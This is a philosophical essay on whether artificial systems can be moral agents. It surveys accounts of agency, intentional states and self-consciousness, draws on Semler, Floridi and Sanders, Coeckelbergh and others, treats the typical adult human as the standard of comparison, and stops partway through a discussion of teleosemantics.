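# Can an artificial agent be a moral agent? Necessary conditions and the adult human as the standard

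## What an agent is and what a moral agent is

A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and whose acts can be right or wrong. On stricter uses of the term, others must also be able to blame it fairly. Philosophers generally agree that typical adult humans are moral agents, but they disagree about small children, some animals, companies, states and, more recently, machines. To qualify, a machine would have to be an agent, meaning something that acts, and have whatever else makes an agent a moral agent.

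### Acting and merely behaving

What a person does is an act, rather than mere behaviour, when explaining it requires mentioning their mental states. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives the example of John, who drinks some milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes the milk will quench his thirst. Explaining why he drank requires mentioning that fear and belief. When John blinks because sand has got into his eye, or falls because someone shoved him, the sand or the shove is enough to explain what he does, so it is mere behaviour. Philosophers call fears, beliefs, desires and intentions "intentional states". Here "intentional" has a wider meaning than "on purpose" and means only that the state is about something, as John's belief is about milk.

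The usual account of action builds on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it starts from intentional action, which it ties closely to acting for a reason, and treats everything else we do as derived from that. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did, because you meant to turn on the light. The standard theory adds that something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states are the beliefs, desires and intentions that make sense of the act from the agent's own point of view. The encyclopedia's entry on action describes this causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted.

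The theory needs the phrase "in the right way" because an intention can cause the movement it was about without the person having acted. Donald Davidson, who did most to establish the theory, imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and the danger, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his hand comes open. The loosening happened to him, even though he intended it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to rule such cases out. Finding an inner state in a machine that looks like a goal, and an output that fits it, would therefore not be enough to show that the machine had acted. The state would also have to cause the output in the right way.

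### Thinner accounts, and agency by degrees

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford entry reports, count bacteria as agents, though few people would credit bacteria with beliefs. They define a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in line with a goal. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, and its goal is simply to go on existing. Minimal agency requires little mental capacity, but it does require a metabolism that keeps the agent going, so the account excludes artificial systems.

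Other accounts of agency don't require a metabolism. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin concludes that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples which output goes with which input; in reinforcement learning, it tries things out and collects rewards. Both kinds of program learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only the reinforcement learner becomes sensitive to the consequences of its outputs, so it may give up a reward now for a better position later. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that a system's degree of agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference.

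Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, count a bacterium as an agent but argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they pursue objectives that someone else has fixed and do not adapt to their surroundings as they go. The first reason looks weak by itself, since a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. The second depends on the system. A program that keeps learning from the effects of its outputs is at least harder to rule out as an agent than a chatbot that has stopped learning.

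Engineers use the word "agent" more freely. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives an account of agents that doesn't require mental states like ours. So selling a product as an "AI agent" does not show that it acts in the sense that John acts when he drinks his milk.

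Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as having five dimensions rather than choosing one of these accounts. Most of the dimensions match an existing theory. Each system has a profile across the five, so there may be no answer to which of two systems has more agency overall.

| Dimension | What a minimal score takes | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out or maintaining certain states across many situations | Bacteria, chess programs | A pocket calculator |
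| Autonomy | Starting to behave without someone else's prompting | Animals, game-playing reinforcement learners | A television, a chatbot waiting for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else as go-between | Animals, goal-directed robots | A language model that only produces text |
| Planning | Having learned that one outcome is useful for reaching another | Scrub jays, reinforcement learners | A system whose means-to-end behaviour is all hard-wired |
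| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals | Bacteria |

Each of Dung's five dimensions of agency comes in degrees. Cats count as highly autonomous because they pick up new preferences over their lives. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension, and Dung proposes that it would be enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. A system's scores can change for reasons that have little to do with its internal workings. Dung denies efficacy only to unaugmented language models, and the same model would score higher on efficacy if it had tools for running code or sending messages.

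A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy, the power to affect the world. It would be odd to say that such a patient had become less of a moral agent. This suggests that efficacy, however much it matters for safety, does not distinguish moral agents from other agents, and that intentionality is a more promising criterion.

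### A dog, a toddler and an adult

Suppose a dog and an adult human each take a sausage from someone else's plate. The dog acts, because it wants the sausage, sees it and goes for it. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts dogs as agents for this kind of reason, whereas a tree that grows leaves performs no act. But the dog does no wrong, and neither does the bear that steals food from campers in Formosa and colleagues' example. Himma reports a general view that a moral agent must also be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. We blame the adult because adults normally meet both conditions.

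The toddler is harder to classify. Brey leaves young children out altogether. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, distinguishes a basic kind of moral agency, which requires desires about what others think and feel, from a more flexible kind, which requires using moral reasons to guide one's actions. Nailer tentatively concludes from the psychological evidence that the first appears at about 18 months of age and the second no earlier than about three and a half years. On that account, a two-year-old who grabs the sausage may already be open to blame in the sense of a negative attitude, but not to a demand that she justify herself. Whether she is a moral agent therefore depends partly on how we propose to treat moral agents.

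Brey's own definition gathers up what most philosophers have had in mind. On what he calls the standard conception, moral agents

- can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong;
- are beings whom others expect to keep to moral standards;
- bear moral responsibility for their actions and must account for the consequences.

A man who finds a wallet illustrates the first part. He weighs keeping it against handing it in, judges that handing it in is right, forms the intention to do so and takes it to the police. The expectation in the second part is normative. We think people ought to behave morally, even though we know they often don't. Brey presents the third part as a corollary of the other two. Since people can act morally and we expect them to, we praise them when they do and blame them when they don't. The capacity to reason and act morally is therefore the most important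 part, because an expectation is a fact about the people who have it, and it would be a mistake to expect good conduct from something incapable of it.

### Duties, competence, answerability and blame

These features occur together in adults, so it is easy to overlook that they are distinct. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis on whether AI systems are moral agents, Semler (2025) finds that the standard definitions mix them up. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality", then adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines them as those who can act competently in moral matters, then adds that they govern themselves and are answerable to others. Semler counts eight things "moral agent" might mean and complains that neither definition makes clear which of them are essential.

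We sometimes address a moral demand to something that we do not think could deserve punishment in the full sense. In *Collectives and moral agency* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Haksar remarks that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, yet nobody thinks the child would deserve to suffer for killing as an adult murderer might. We also say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries, though the idea of the Fund deserving to suffer makes no sense.

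An agent can also be competent without being answerable for what it does. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane more fairly and efficiently than the human officials. If it went wrong, engineers would repair or reprogram it, and Moor calls it responsible only in the sense that it caused the trouble. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates moral competence from moral agency, which it defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. Semler would separate the two parts of that definition, since she distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be blameworthy.

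### Moral agents and moral patients

Moral agency concerns what a being can do and answer for, whereas a moral patient is a being to whom others owe consideration for its own sake. Haksar (1998) calls such a being a moral recipient in *Agents versus recipients*. On the Kantian view, as Haksar describes it, moral agents and moral patients are the same beings, because only persons have duties and we owe duties directly only to persons. Cruelty to animals is wrong, on this view, because it may indirectly harm people. Utilitarians extend consideration to every being that can feel, so they count the dog with the sausage as a patient but not an agent.

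Haksar thinks every moral agent is also a moral patient, unless "moral agent" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Semler says the common view similarly treats moral agents as a subset of moral patients, but sees no obvious reason why they must be. One could argue that every moral agent is a patient because being a patient and being a moral agent both require sentience. But the claim that moral agency requires sentience needs its own argument, and Semler rejects it. Formosa and colleagues, who think that patients must be conscious, suggest that a future machine might act morally in some limited way without consciousness, and so be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

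This matters for reading the literature, because some definitions assume an answer to the question. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes artificial moral agents, in a substantial sense of the term, as having both rights and responsibilities. The responsibilities go with being an agent, but it is a further claim that rights do too.

### Three uses of "artificial moral agent"

Computer scientists use the phrase "moral agent" in their own ways, often to mean less than it suggests. Moor's four grades of ethical agent show the range of meanings.

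An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has good or bad effects. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments and the robot camel jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He advised engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents and leave full ones to speculation.

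Semler calls work in this spirit separatist because it treats artificial moral agency as distinct from moral agency proper. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen want systems that behave as if they were moral agents, whether or not they really are. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) still uses the term this way, applying it to AI systems that make moral decisions without human intervention or can reason morally, and grants that they "do not check all the boxes of a traditional moral agent". Moor's explicit agents fit here a little less neatly, because he describes them as acting from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them, which sounds a lot like acting for moral reasons. But his test is whether they decide well and can give persuasive justifications, and a system could pass that test while it remained open whether it acts in the full sense.

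Revisionist writers change the definition of a moral agent so that machines can meet it, as Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders did with conditions that don't mention a mind. The largest group, which Semler calls accommodating writers, keeps the traditional concept and asks whether a machine could satisfy it. Its members disagree substantively about the answer. On the separatist use of the term, artificial moral agents clearly exist already, while on the revisionist use, the answer depends on whether we should accept the new definition.

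### The disputed step

Arguments that an artificial system is a moral agent in the traditional sense usually start from two claims. The first is that the system has intentional states. The second is that it responds to reasons, in that it acts differently when the reasons are different.

*Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. It argues that a model could not handle demanding conversations unless it could track what its users want, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should not respond to its own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide a model's outputs at all, and holds that moral responsibility would in any case require an agent that makes commitments and owns its actions. The inference from tracking reasons to having them certainly needs more support,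 since a good salesman can closely track a customer's reasons without sharing any of them.

Even if both starting claims are true of some system, the conclusion does not follow. A dog that wants a sausage but leaves it alone when its owner is in the room seems to have intentional states and to respond to at least some reasons, yet it is not a moral agent. One can object that a dog never considers reasons as reasons, which is what *Against Coercion* means by responding to them. But an agent could consider reasons in this way, and deliberate with great care, only about how to win at chess. Nothing in its deliberations would bear on right and wrong, and it is hard to see what would make it a moral agent.

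So the argument needs at least one more premise, and the serious disagreement is over which one. Candidates include a grasp of moral concepts, an understanding of why acts are wrong, values that are the agent's own, and consciousness. Typical adults have all of these, so we cannot tell from adults alone which ones a moral agent could do without.

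## The adult human as the standard of comparison

Inquiry into moral agency usually starts from the typical adult human because it is the only example that nearly everyone accepts. An account that excluded ordinary adults would probably be an account of something else. We have much less basis for judging unfamiliar candidates. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who arrives on Earth, speaks English and deals with people easily, but whose body works in ways that scientists can't yet explain. Some people would call TJ a moral agent because TJ resembles us, and others would disagree because of the differences. To settle the matter, we would need to know which resemblances count, including whether it would make a difference if TJ's brain turned out to consist of gummy worms or if someone had designed TJ in a laboratory.

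### What a single example can prove

If we grant that typical adults are moral agents, some things follow about other candidates and some don't.

- If some adults who are plainly moral agents lack a feature, it isn't necessary. Many adults don't have two working eyes, so a moral agent doesn't need them.
- If all adults have a feature, we learn nothing about whether it is necessary. Every adult was once a child, but that doesn't show that a moral agent must have had a childhood.
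- All the features of an adult, taken together, are sufficient. Anything exactly like her in every respect would be a moral agent too. But a much smaller set of features might also be sufficient, and there might be several such sets.

To show that a moral agent must have some feature, we need an argument that nothing could be a moral agent without it, however many adult humans have it. People who had only ever seen pendulum clocks might conclude that a clock needs a pendulum. But a quartz watch uses a regularly vibrating crystal to do the same job, and a sundial tells the time without anything that swings or vibrates. To find out what a clock needs, they would have to ask what clocks do and what that requires, rather than examine more pendulum clocks.

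The features all adults share might not even be sufficient for moral agency. Semler notes that rationalists, following Kant, put reason at the centre of moral agency, while sentimentalists, following Hume, put emotion there. Suppose both are partly right. One man keeps his promises because he sees that he couldn't want everyone to break theirs, and another keeps his because he can't bear to let people down. If the first qualifies as a moral agent through reason and the second through emotion, then what qualifies each man need not be a feature they share.

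Moral agency may require an ability that adults don't use every time they act morally. Sebastián (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, points out that someone who sees a drowning child may jump in without thinking and still be responding to a moral reason. A good act therefore doesn't require conscious deliberation beforehand. But the rescuer can deliberate on other occasions, so the case doesn't show that a being unable to deliberate at all could be a moral agent. Showing that would require an undisputed moral agent who lacked the ability, and such an agent is hard to find among typical adults.

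A few philosophers reject the starting point. Galen Strawson, whose scepticism Semler mentions and sets aside, argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. People act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for the way they are. That would require them to have made themselves, on the basis of some earlier nature that they had also made, and so on without end. The argument does not depend on whether the laws of nature fix everything in advance.

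If Strawson is right, typical adults are not moral agents in any sense that requires ultimate responsibility, so we have no example of such an agent to compare machines with. But adults would still recognise moral reasons and act on them, so they could serve as the standard for agents whose acts can be right or wrong. The argument would also remove one supposed advantage of adults over machines, since neither adults nor machines create themselves. Many people are more confident that some murderers deserve blame than that blame requires self-creation, and for them the argument is a reason to reject that requirement.

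### Semler's warnings and her method

Semler gives three warnings about depending on the human example. First, we shouldn't assume that what is sufficient for moral agency in humans is necessary in general. She names self-consciousness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) as features we may be tempted to treat this way. Second, we shouldn't confuse moral agency with things that accompany it in humans, such as moral emotions. Third, we shouldn't assume that all moral agents are alike. There may be several kinds of moral agent, or several ways of becoming one, including some that don't involve biology.

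These warnings rule out only bad arguments. Someone who thinks a moral agent must be conscious can accept all three and then explain why consciousness is different.

Semler's own method is to look for capacities of the candidate itself that are relevant to acting morally. On this approach, being human is no better a criterion than having two eyes. Each capacity must be testable in principle, and different materials must be able to realise it, as a crystal and a pendulum can both keep time. The approach is broadly functionalist in that what matters about a capacity is what it does, not what it is made of. Semler points out in support that we already ascribe mental states to animals, and that findings on brain plasticity suggest the same capacity can have more than one physical basis.

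Semler's demand for testability requires only that a test be possible. She doesn't claim that we have good tests now, or that a convincing conversation would be one. Her approach therefore excludes the view that a moral agent needs some feature that nobody could ever detect. She replies that if moral agency did depend on such a feature, no other approach could tell us who had it either. That is true, but it concerns what we can find out, and someone who believes in a hidden condition could fairly answer that we then can't tell who is a moral agent.

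Semler argues for grouping these capacities under a single heading, rather than examining each by itself, because they may matter in combination even when they don't matter singly. Perhaps neither sentience nor autonomy alone gives a being a right to life, but the two together do. Blame may well work the same way. We hesitate to blame someone who understood that an act was wrong but couldn't help doing it, or someone who could have avoided it but had no idea that it was wrong.

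### Is self-consciousness necessary?

Typical adults are self-conscious, and many philosophers have thought this essential to moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, propose that a moral agent must have a suitable body, live among other moral agents, be alive, have sophisticated concepts, be aware of itself, and be able to communicate through signs. They don't think meeting these conditions is sufficient. They count something as alive if it continually produces and maintains itself, whatever it is made of and whether or not it evolved. In a companion paper, *When is any agent a moral agent?*, they call the question about artefacts a useful way into the discussion but ultimately misleading, because they want conditions that apply to any agent.

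They require much more than the unreflective sense of self that lets a creature act here and now. The agent must have an explicit concept of itself as a thinking being with intentions. They argue that we can't hold someone responsible for an act if she has no idea that she, rather than someone else, could be the one responsible. She must also be able to hold herself responsible, which they think takes full self-consciousness.

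Parthemore and Whitby's argument gives a reason for requiring self-consciousness, which is better than just observing that all adults happen to have it. But they define a moral agent as one whom we can appropriately hold responsible. So their argument can't show that an agent needs self-consciousness for its acts to be wrong, unless doing wrong and being responsible always go together in non-humans too.

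They also disagree with Semler about the burden of proof. They think a researcher who calls an artefact a moral agent although it lacks one of the five features must explain why we should believe it. Semler thinks that whoever calls a feature necessary must defend that claim. Perhaps each is right about a different question. When a robot lacks something that every known moral agent has, we have a reason to be cautious in how we treat it, but not yet a reason to think that moral agency requires the missing thing.

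Sebastián argues that to be responsible for an act, an agent must be aware of the act, whether it is right or wrong, its consequences and the alternatives. He sees no obstacle in principle to an artificial system representing the last three, but thinks the difficulty is being aware of the act as one's own. In his example, Marta believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, but a trick of the light hides the change when she looks in the mirror, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows this about Marta but doesn't know "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19". Sebastián concludes that she isn't responsible for going out infected.

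Philosophers call thoughts of this kind first-person or *de se* thoughts, and no amount of impersonal information seems to be enough to produce one. Sebastián illustrates this by adapting a thought experiment from David Lewis. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every impersonal fact about the place they are in, including that R2D2 is beeping while C3PO talks. Neither can work out from those facts which robot it is. Giving each robot a name or a label wouldn't help. Sebastián thinks Parthemore and Whitby's condition is insufficient for the same reason, since Marta could know that Marta is a thinking being with intentions and still not know that she is Marta.

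The example concerns a single occasion, and Marta is capable of first-person thought. But an agent that could never think of an act as its own would always be in Marta's position, so it would always have her excuse. This supports the claim that first-person thought is necessary for blame. The argument is less persuasive about wrongness, because one can say that Marta did wrong by exposing the audience to infection but had a good excuse.

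How much self-consciousness does the argument require? Imagine a delivery robot that has "Unit 7" stored as its name and receives the message "Unit 7 is leaking oil". The name is useful only if the message leads the robot to stop its own wheels. If such messages reliably do that, and change its other plans accordingly, the robot has something that works much like the thought "I am leaking oil", though it may have no conception of itself as a thinker. Whether this is a genuine first-person thought depends on what such thoughts are, and Sebastián says we don't yet have a satisfactory theory of them. People usually assume that they involve consciousness but, as he notes, Cappelen and Dever deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, this particular objection to the idea of responsible machines fails.

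Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, accepts Sebastián's condition and argues for a further one. If knowing oneself to be the author of an act presupposes awareness of a self, then we can't decide whether machines could be responsible without deciding what selves are. Perconti (2026) focuses on the social use of self-consciousness, which gives agents a fairly durable first-person position from which they can monitor their states, connect episodes into a history and remain answerable for their commitments. This helps explain why self-consciousness matters for promises and apologies, which make sense only if the same party still exists later. But if this is its function, a functionalist will ask whether something else could perform it. A company, for example, remains answerable for its contracts through its records and officers, though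 few people think it is self-aware.

### Choosing a different level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, would rather not begin with the adult mind at all. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it, meaning the set of features that we have chosen to observe. A mechanic and an insurer attend to different features of the same car, and each description is useful for its own purpose. At the level that Floridi and Sanders recommend, an agent has three properties:

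- interactivity: it responds to its surroundings, and acts on them;
- autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes, so that it appears to learn from experience.

An agent is a moral agent, on their view, if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

They use Menace to show why the level matters. Donald Michie built this device from matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of the roughly 300 boxes stands for a position in the game, and Menace moves by a random draw from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a win, the operator adds more of those beads, and in time Menace stops losing. An observer who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace isn't adaptive. Over a long series the observer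 sees its play improve, and at that level Menace is an agent. If the observer can also see into the boxes, they find only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

The main advantage of this approach is that we can assess a machine's conduct without first settling what goes on in its mind. Suppose that a human and an artificial carer both respond to their patients, make their own decisions and learn from the results. One kills a patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders ask why only one of them should count as a moral agent if nothing we observe shows which is which. Tollon (2019) defends a similar view in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, on the ground that we can't verify inner states even in other people. Floridi and Sanders also distinguish being accountable for an evil, which means being its source, from being responsible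 for it and open to blame. They can therefore say that a program did something evil, and that someone should modify or delete it, without blaming it.

Semler replies that people who want to revise a concept must explain why it needs revising and what justifies the new version. The difficulty of detecting minds doesn't seem to be enough reason to revise one. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find in Johansson's work a way to handle this difficulty without changing the concept. We could still require beliefs and desires, and perhaps even consciousness, but treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of them as if it had them.

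It is also odd for a kind of agency to disappear when we look inside the machine, as Menace's does. Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others, so the choice of level isn't arbitrary. But then they need to explain why a level that leaves out intentions is the right one for moral purposes, which their opponents deny. Adopting their levels also doesn't by itself show that machines can be moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to bring out differences between human moral agents and computers.

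Typical adults pass Floridi and Sanders's test, as they should. So do many animals, which Floridi and Sanders count as moral agents without requiring emotions or mental states. A dog that takes a sausage from someone's plate would presumably qualify, and the test does not require that the dog be able to act for a moral reason. Still, Floridi and Sanders are right to separate causing harm from deserving blame for it. When a program that learns does damage nobody foresaw, it is useful to identify the program as the source and correct it. We can do that without calling the program a moral agent, just as an engineer can trace a power cut to a faulty switch.

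### Appearances and relationships

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks that Floridi and Sanders make the same mistake as the people they criticise, because both assume that we can find out what is going on inside a machine. In daily life we blame people according to how they appear to us, without inspecting their minds, and courts too can only reconstruct a defendant's state of mind from outward evidence. Coeckelbergh proposes to treat robots the same way. If a robot ever appears free, rational and morally sensitive in the way a human moral agent does, we may ascribe "virtual" moral agency to it and hold it virtually responsible. Virtual punishment would require only that it appear to suffer. He therefore keeps the adult human as the standard but applies it to outward performance. In his judgement, no robot of the time met this standard.

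Our practice doesn't fully support Coeckelbergh's appeal to appearances. Semler describes someone who forms a relationship with a voice on the telephone, learns that it is an automated response, and withdraws the moral standing they had given it, even though it sounds the same as before. This suggests that we ordinarily treat appearances as evidence of something else, and change our minds when we get better evidence. Coeckelbergh agrees that some ways of going by appearances are better than others, but it is hard to see what makes them better unless they are more likely to get the facts right.

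Appearances are also easy to manufacture, and as Semler says, companies have an incentive to make people want to use their products. Even so, Coeckelbergh is right that outward evidence is all we have about anyone, and Semler relies on it too when she demands testable capacities. But she wants the evidence to show whether a candidate has the capacities a moral agent needs. Coeckelbergh leaves that question open and thinks appearance alone is enough to justify ascribing virtual agency.

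David Gunkel focuses on relationships. According to Semler, he takes seriously the idea, from a tradition that begins with Emmanuel Levinas, that ethics may come before ontology. On this view, we first respond to something as a being that matters morally, and only afterwards credit it with the properties that are supposed to justify our response. History gives this view some support. The foreword to *The Machine Question* (2012), a conference volume that Gunkel edited with Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance, describes how ethics at first concerned only "other men" and has since come to include foreigners, women and animals. People who excluded others could usually name some capacity that the others supposedly lacked, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of any new list of capacities.

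Semler thinks that relationships are more open to bias, since dominant groups have also excluded people by judging them incapable of the right sort of relationship. We also have no history with TJ, so it is unclear what a relational view would imply about TJ. Her main objection is that relationships depend on capacities a being already has. More people now keep pigs as pets, and people have come to think that pigs matter more morally. The relationship helped owners notice that pigs are intelligent and able to learn, but pigs could enter into it only because they already had these capacities. Similarly, dogs are easier to befriend than shrimps, but we learn very little from this about whether shrimps can suffer.

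These examples concern moral patients, and Semler acknowledges that most of the debate does too. Relationships may matter more for moral agents. A creature can presumably suffer without company, but it may be unable to learn to give and accept moral reasons without others. Parthemore and Whitby hold that there is no moral agent in a moral vacuum, because agents share moral reasoning. If so, relationships help to create moral agents as well as to reveal them. A criteria-based account could be compatible with this, if relationships help create moral agents by developing the relevant capacities. Such an account would also keep one advantage over Gunkel's approach, since evidence can refute a false claim about what someone can do, but it's not obvious what could refute a refusal to relate to them.

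### Decisions and practices

Some philosophers think that moral standing is partly up to us. Semler reports that Joanna Bryson, writing about moral patients, treats the place of AI in our moral systems as a question about what we ought to do, not as a fact to discover. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller hold that nothing obliges us to draw conclusions about the moral status of computer systems, whatever features they show, because such systems are never fully independent of their designers. The idea has obvious appeal in the case of machines because we decide whether to build them and what they will be able to do, so we can try not to make artificial members of the moral community if we don't want any.

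Semler agrees that we choose what to build. But if a machine met the criteria for moral agency, she argues, it would be a moral agent whether or not anyone had wanted one. Having designers wouldn't set it apart from people, who aren't fully independent of their genes and parents either. And if existing moral agents could decide who else counts, they could exclude anyone they liked. A sensible version of the view would therefore require us to decide consistently, which means judging machines by the same capacities that lead us to count humans as moral agents.

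This is a convincing reply to arbitrary exclusion, but it doesn't show that we discovered the grounds rather than decided on them. One community might blame anyone who knows a rule and breaks it, while another blames only those who also understand the point of the rule. Both could be consistent. Semler would want to know which has the better account of blame, whereas a defender of the decision view could say that there is nothing further to know. Even someone who sides with Semler may have to settle some questions by decision, such as exactly how much understanding is enough.

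Behdadi and Munthe would give up the search for conditions for moral agency. They find that people in the debate use "moral agency" in so many ways that it is often unclear whether they disagree, and that the debate offers little help in deciding what to do about actual machines. They propose asking instead how far artificial entities should enter human practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding someone responsible when things go wrong. For example, a hospital that uses an automated system has to settle who is responsible for its errors without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether the system has a mind. They also recommend a precautionary approach, on which it is better to wrongly treat something as a moral agent than to wrongly exclude a real one.

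Semler sees the confusion as a reason to make the concept clearer. Moral agents have a distinctive role in the moral community, and we can't tell what should have that role if we stop asking what it requires. She also doesn't think a good record is enough. If an oracle had usually answered moral questions correctly, but no one could discern how, even a person who cares only about outcomes might hesitate to use it. Without some sign that it picks out what is morally relevant, there would be little reason to expect its next answer to be right.

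Questions about practices soon become questions about capacities. It is pointless to demand an apology from something that couldn't understand what it was apologising for, or to rely on a promise from something that will have forgotten it by tomorrow. But these practices require different capacities, and we can correct a faulty program that has neither. So Behdadi and Munthe may be right that a single verdict on whether a machine is a moral agent wouldn't tell us how to treat it. Their preference for inclusion is harder to accept as a general rule, because if we mistakenly blame a machine, the people who built or deployed it may escape blame they deserve.

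## Beliefs, desires and intentions in an artificial system

Researchers at DeepMind define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Semler reports that they conclude that thermostats and reinforcement-learning programs are agents, provided we count the process that created them as part of the system. By this definition, a thermostat that keeps a ward for premature babies at the right temperature is an agent. It does what a caring nurse would do, but it doesn't act for the nurse's reason, which is that the babies need warmth.

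On the standard theory of action, a moral agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act at all. The DeepMind definition of "agent" requires none of these, so the fact that a thermostat is an agent in that sense doesn't show that it could be a moral agent. A product that plans, uses tools and pursues goals may likewise need more than some knowledge of ethics to become a moral agent.

Semler avoids the problem by requiring that any potential moral agent be capable of intentional action, and therefore have mental states. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) keeps a thin definition of agency but adds intentional states as a condition of moral agency. Either way, someone has to show that the machine has such states. Butlin might object, since he argues that some reinforcement learners act for reasons without having beliefs, desires or intentions. But it is hard to see how a system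 could act for a baby's sake if none of its states are about the baby.

### What it takes to have a belief or an intention

If a hospital robot taking medicine to an upstairs ward finds the lift out of order and takes the ramp instead, the staff might say that it believes the lift is broken and intends to use the ramp. Whether they are literally right depends on what beliefs and intentions are.

Daniel Dennett's answer starts from how we predict things. We can predict a volcano from geology (the physical stance) or an alarm clock from what it is for (the design stance). We usually take the intentional stance towards people, which means ascribing beliefs and desires to them and expecting them to act sensibly given those states. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict from this stance really has beliefs and desires. On this view, the robot believes the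 lift is broken if ascribing that belief helps us predict its behaviour, such as avoiding the lift all morning and trying it again after the repair. It intends to use the ramp if ascribing that intention helps in the same way.

Semler argues that we can ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to a system when doing so is useful for explaining what it does. Following Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, she considers such an explanation good enough if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. If it were enough that we can take the intentional stance toward something, volcanoes would count as wanting to erupt. But if the stance had to be indispensable, people might fail the test, since someone could in principle explain what they do by their neurons alone. That requirement would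 also make minds depend on our ignorance. Ancient peoples explained the wind by intentions until they had a better explanation, and a company could make its product a better candidate for beliefs by keeping its workings secret.

This can make it seem as if whether a system has beliefs depends on who is interpreting it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of intentional states, not as what having them consists in. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes her able to. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states.

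The difference matters for a program that only looks up its replies in an enormous table that someone wrote in advance to cover every possible conversation. If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them helps us predict what it does, this program has beliefs as long as its replies form the right pattern. List can say that the pattern was good evidence of beliefs until we opened the program and found the table.

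Representational accounts attribute beliefs and intentions on the basis of a system's internal states. Gudmunsen uses Fred Dretske's version, drawing on Kendy Hess's application of it to companies. A wolf hunting an injured caribou combines sights, sounds and smells into one internal state, which represents easy prey and guides the chase. Our robot would believe that the lift is broken if it combined its sensor readings into a state that represents a broken lift and then steered by that state. It would intend to take the ramp if it also had a state that represented taking the ramp as what it was going to do, and that state controlled its wheels. Such states must be able to misrepresent, as the robot's belief would if the lift were merely slow.

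According to teleosemantics, an internal state stands for a broken lift, rather than a dark doorway that looks much the same, because of the state's function, which evolution fixes. Gudmunsen finds this the hardest theory for machines to satisfy, because they didn't evolve, and thinks they probably lack intentional states if it is the only true account. A machine's design history might fix the function instead. Training is perhaps a closer match to evolution, because it tends to preserve internal changes that improve performance, so a state might be there because it tracked broken lifts.

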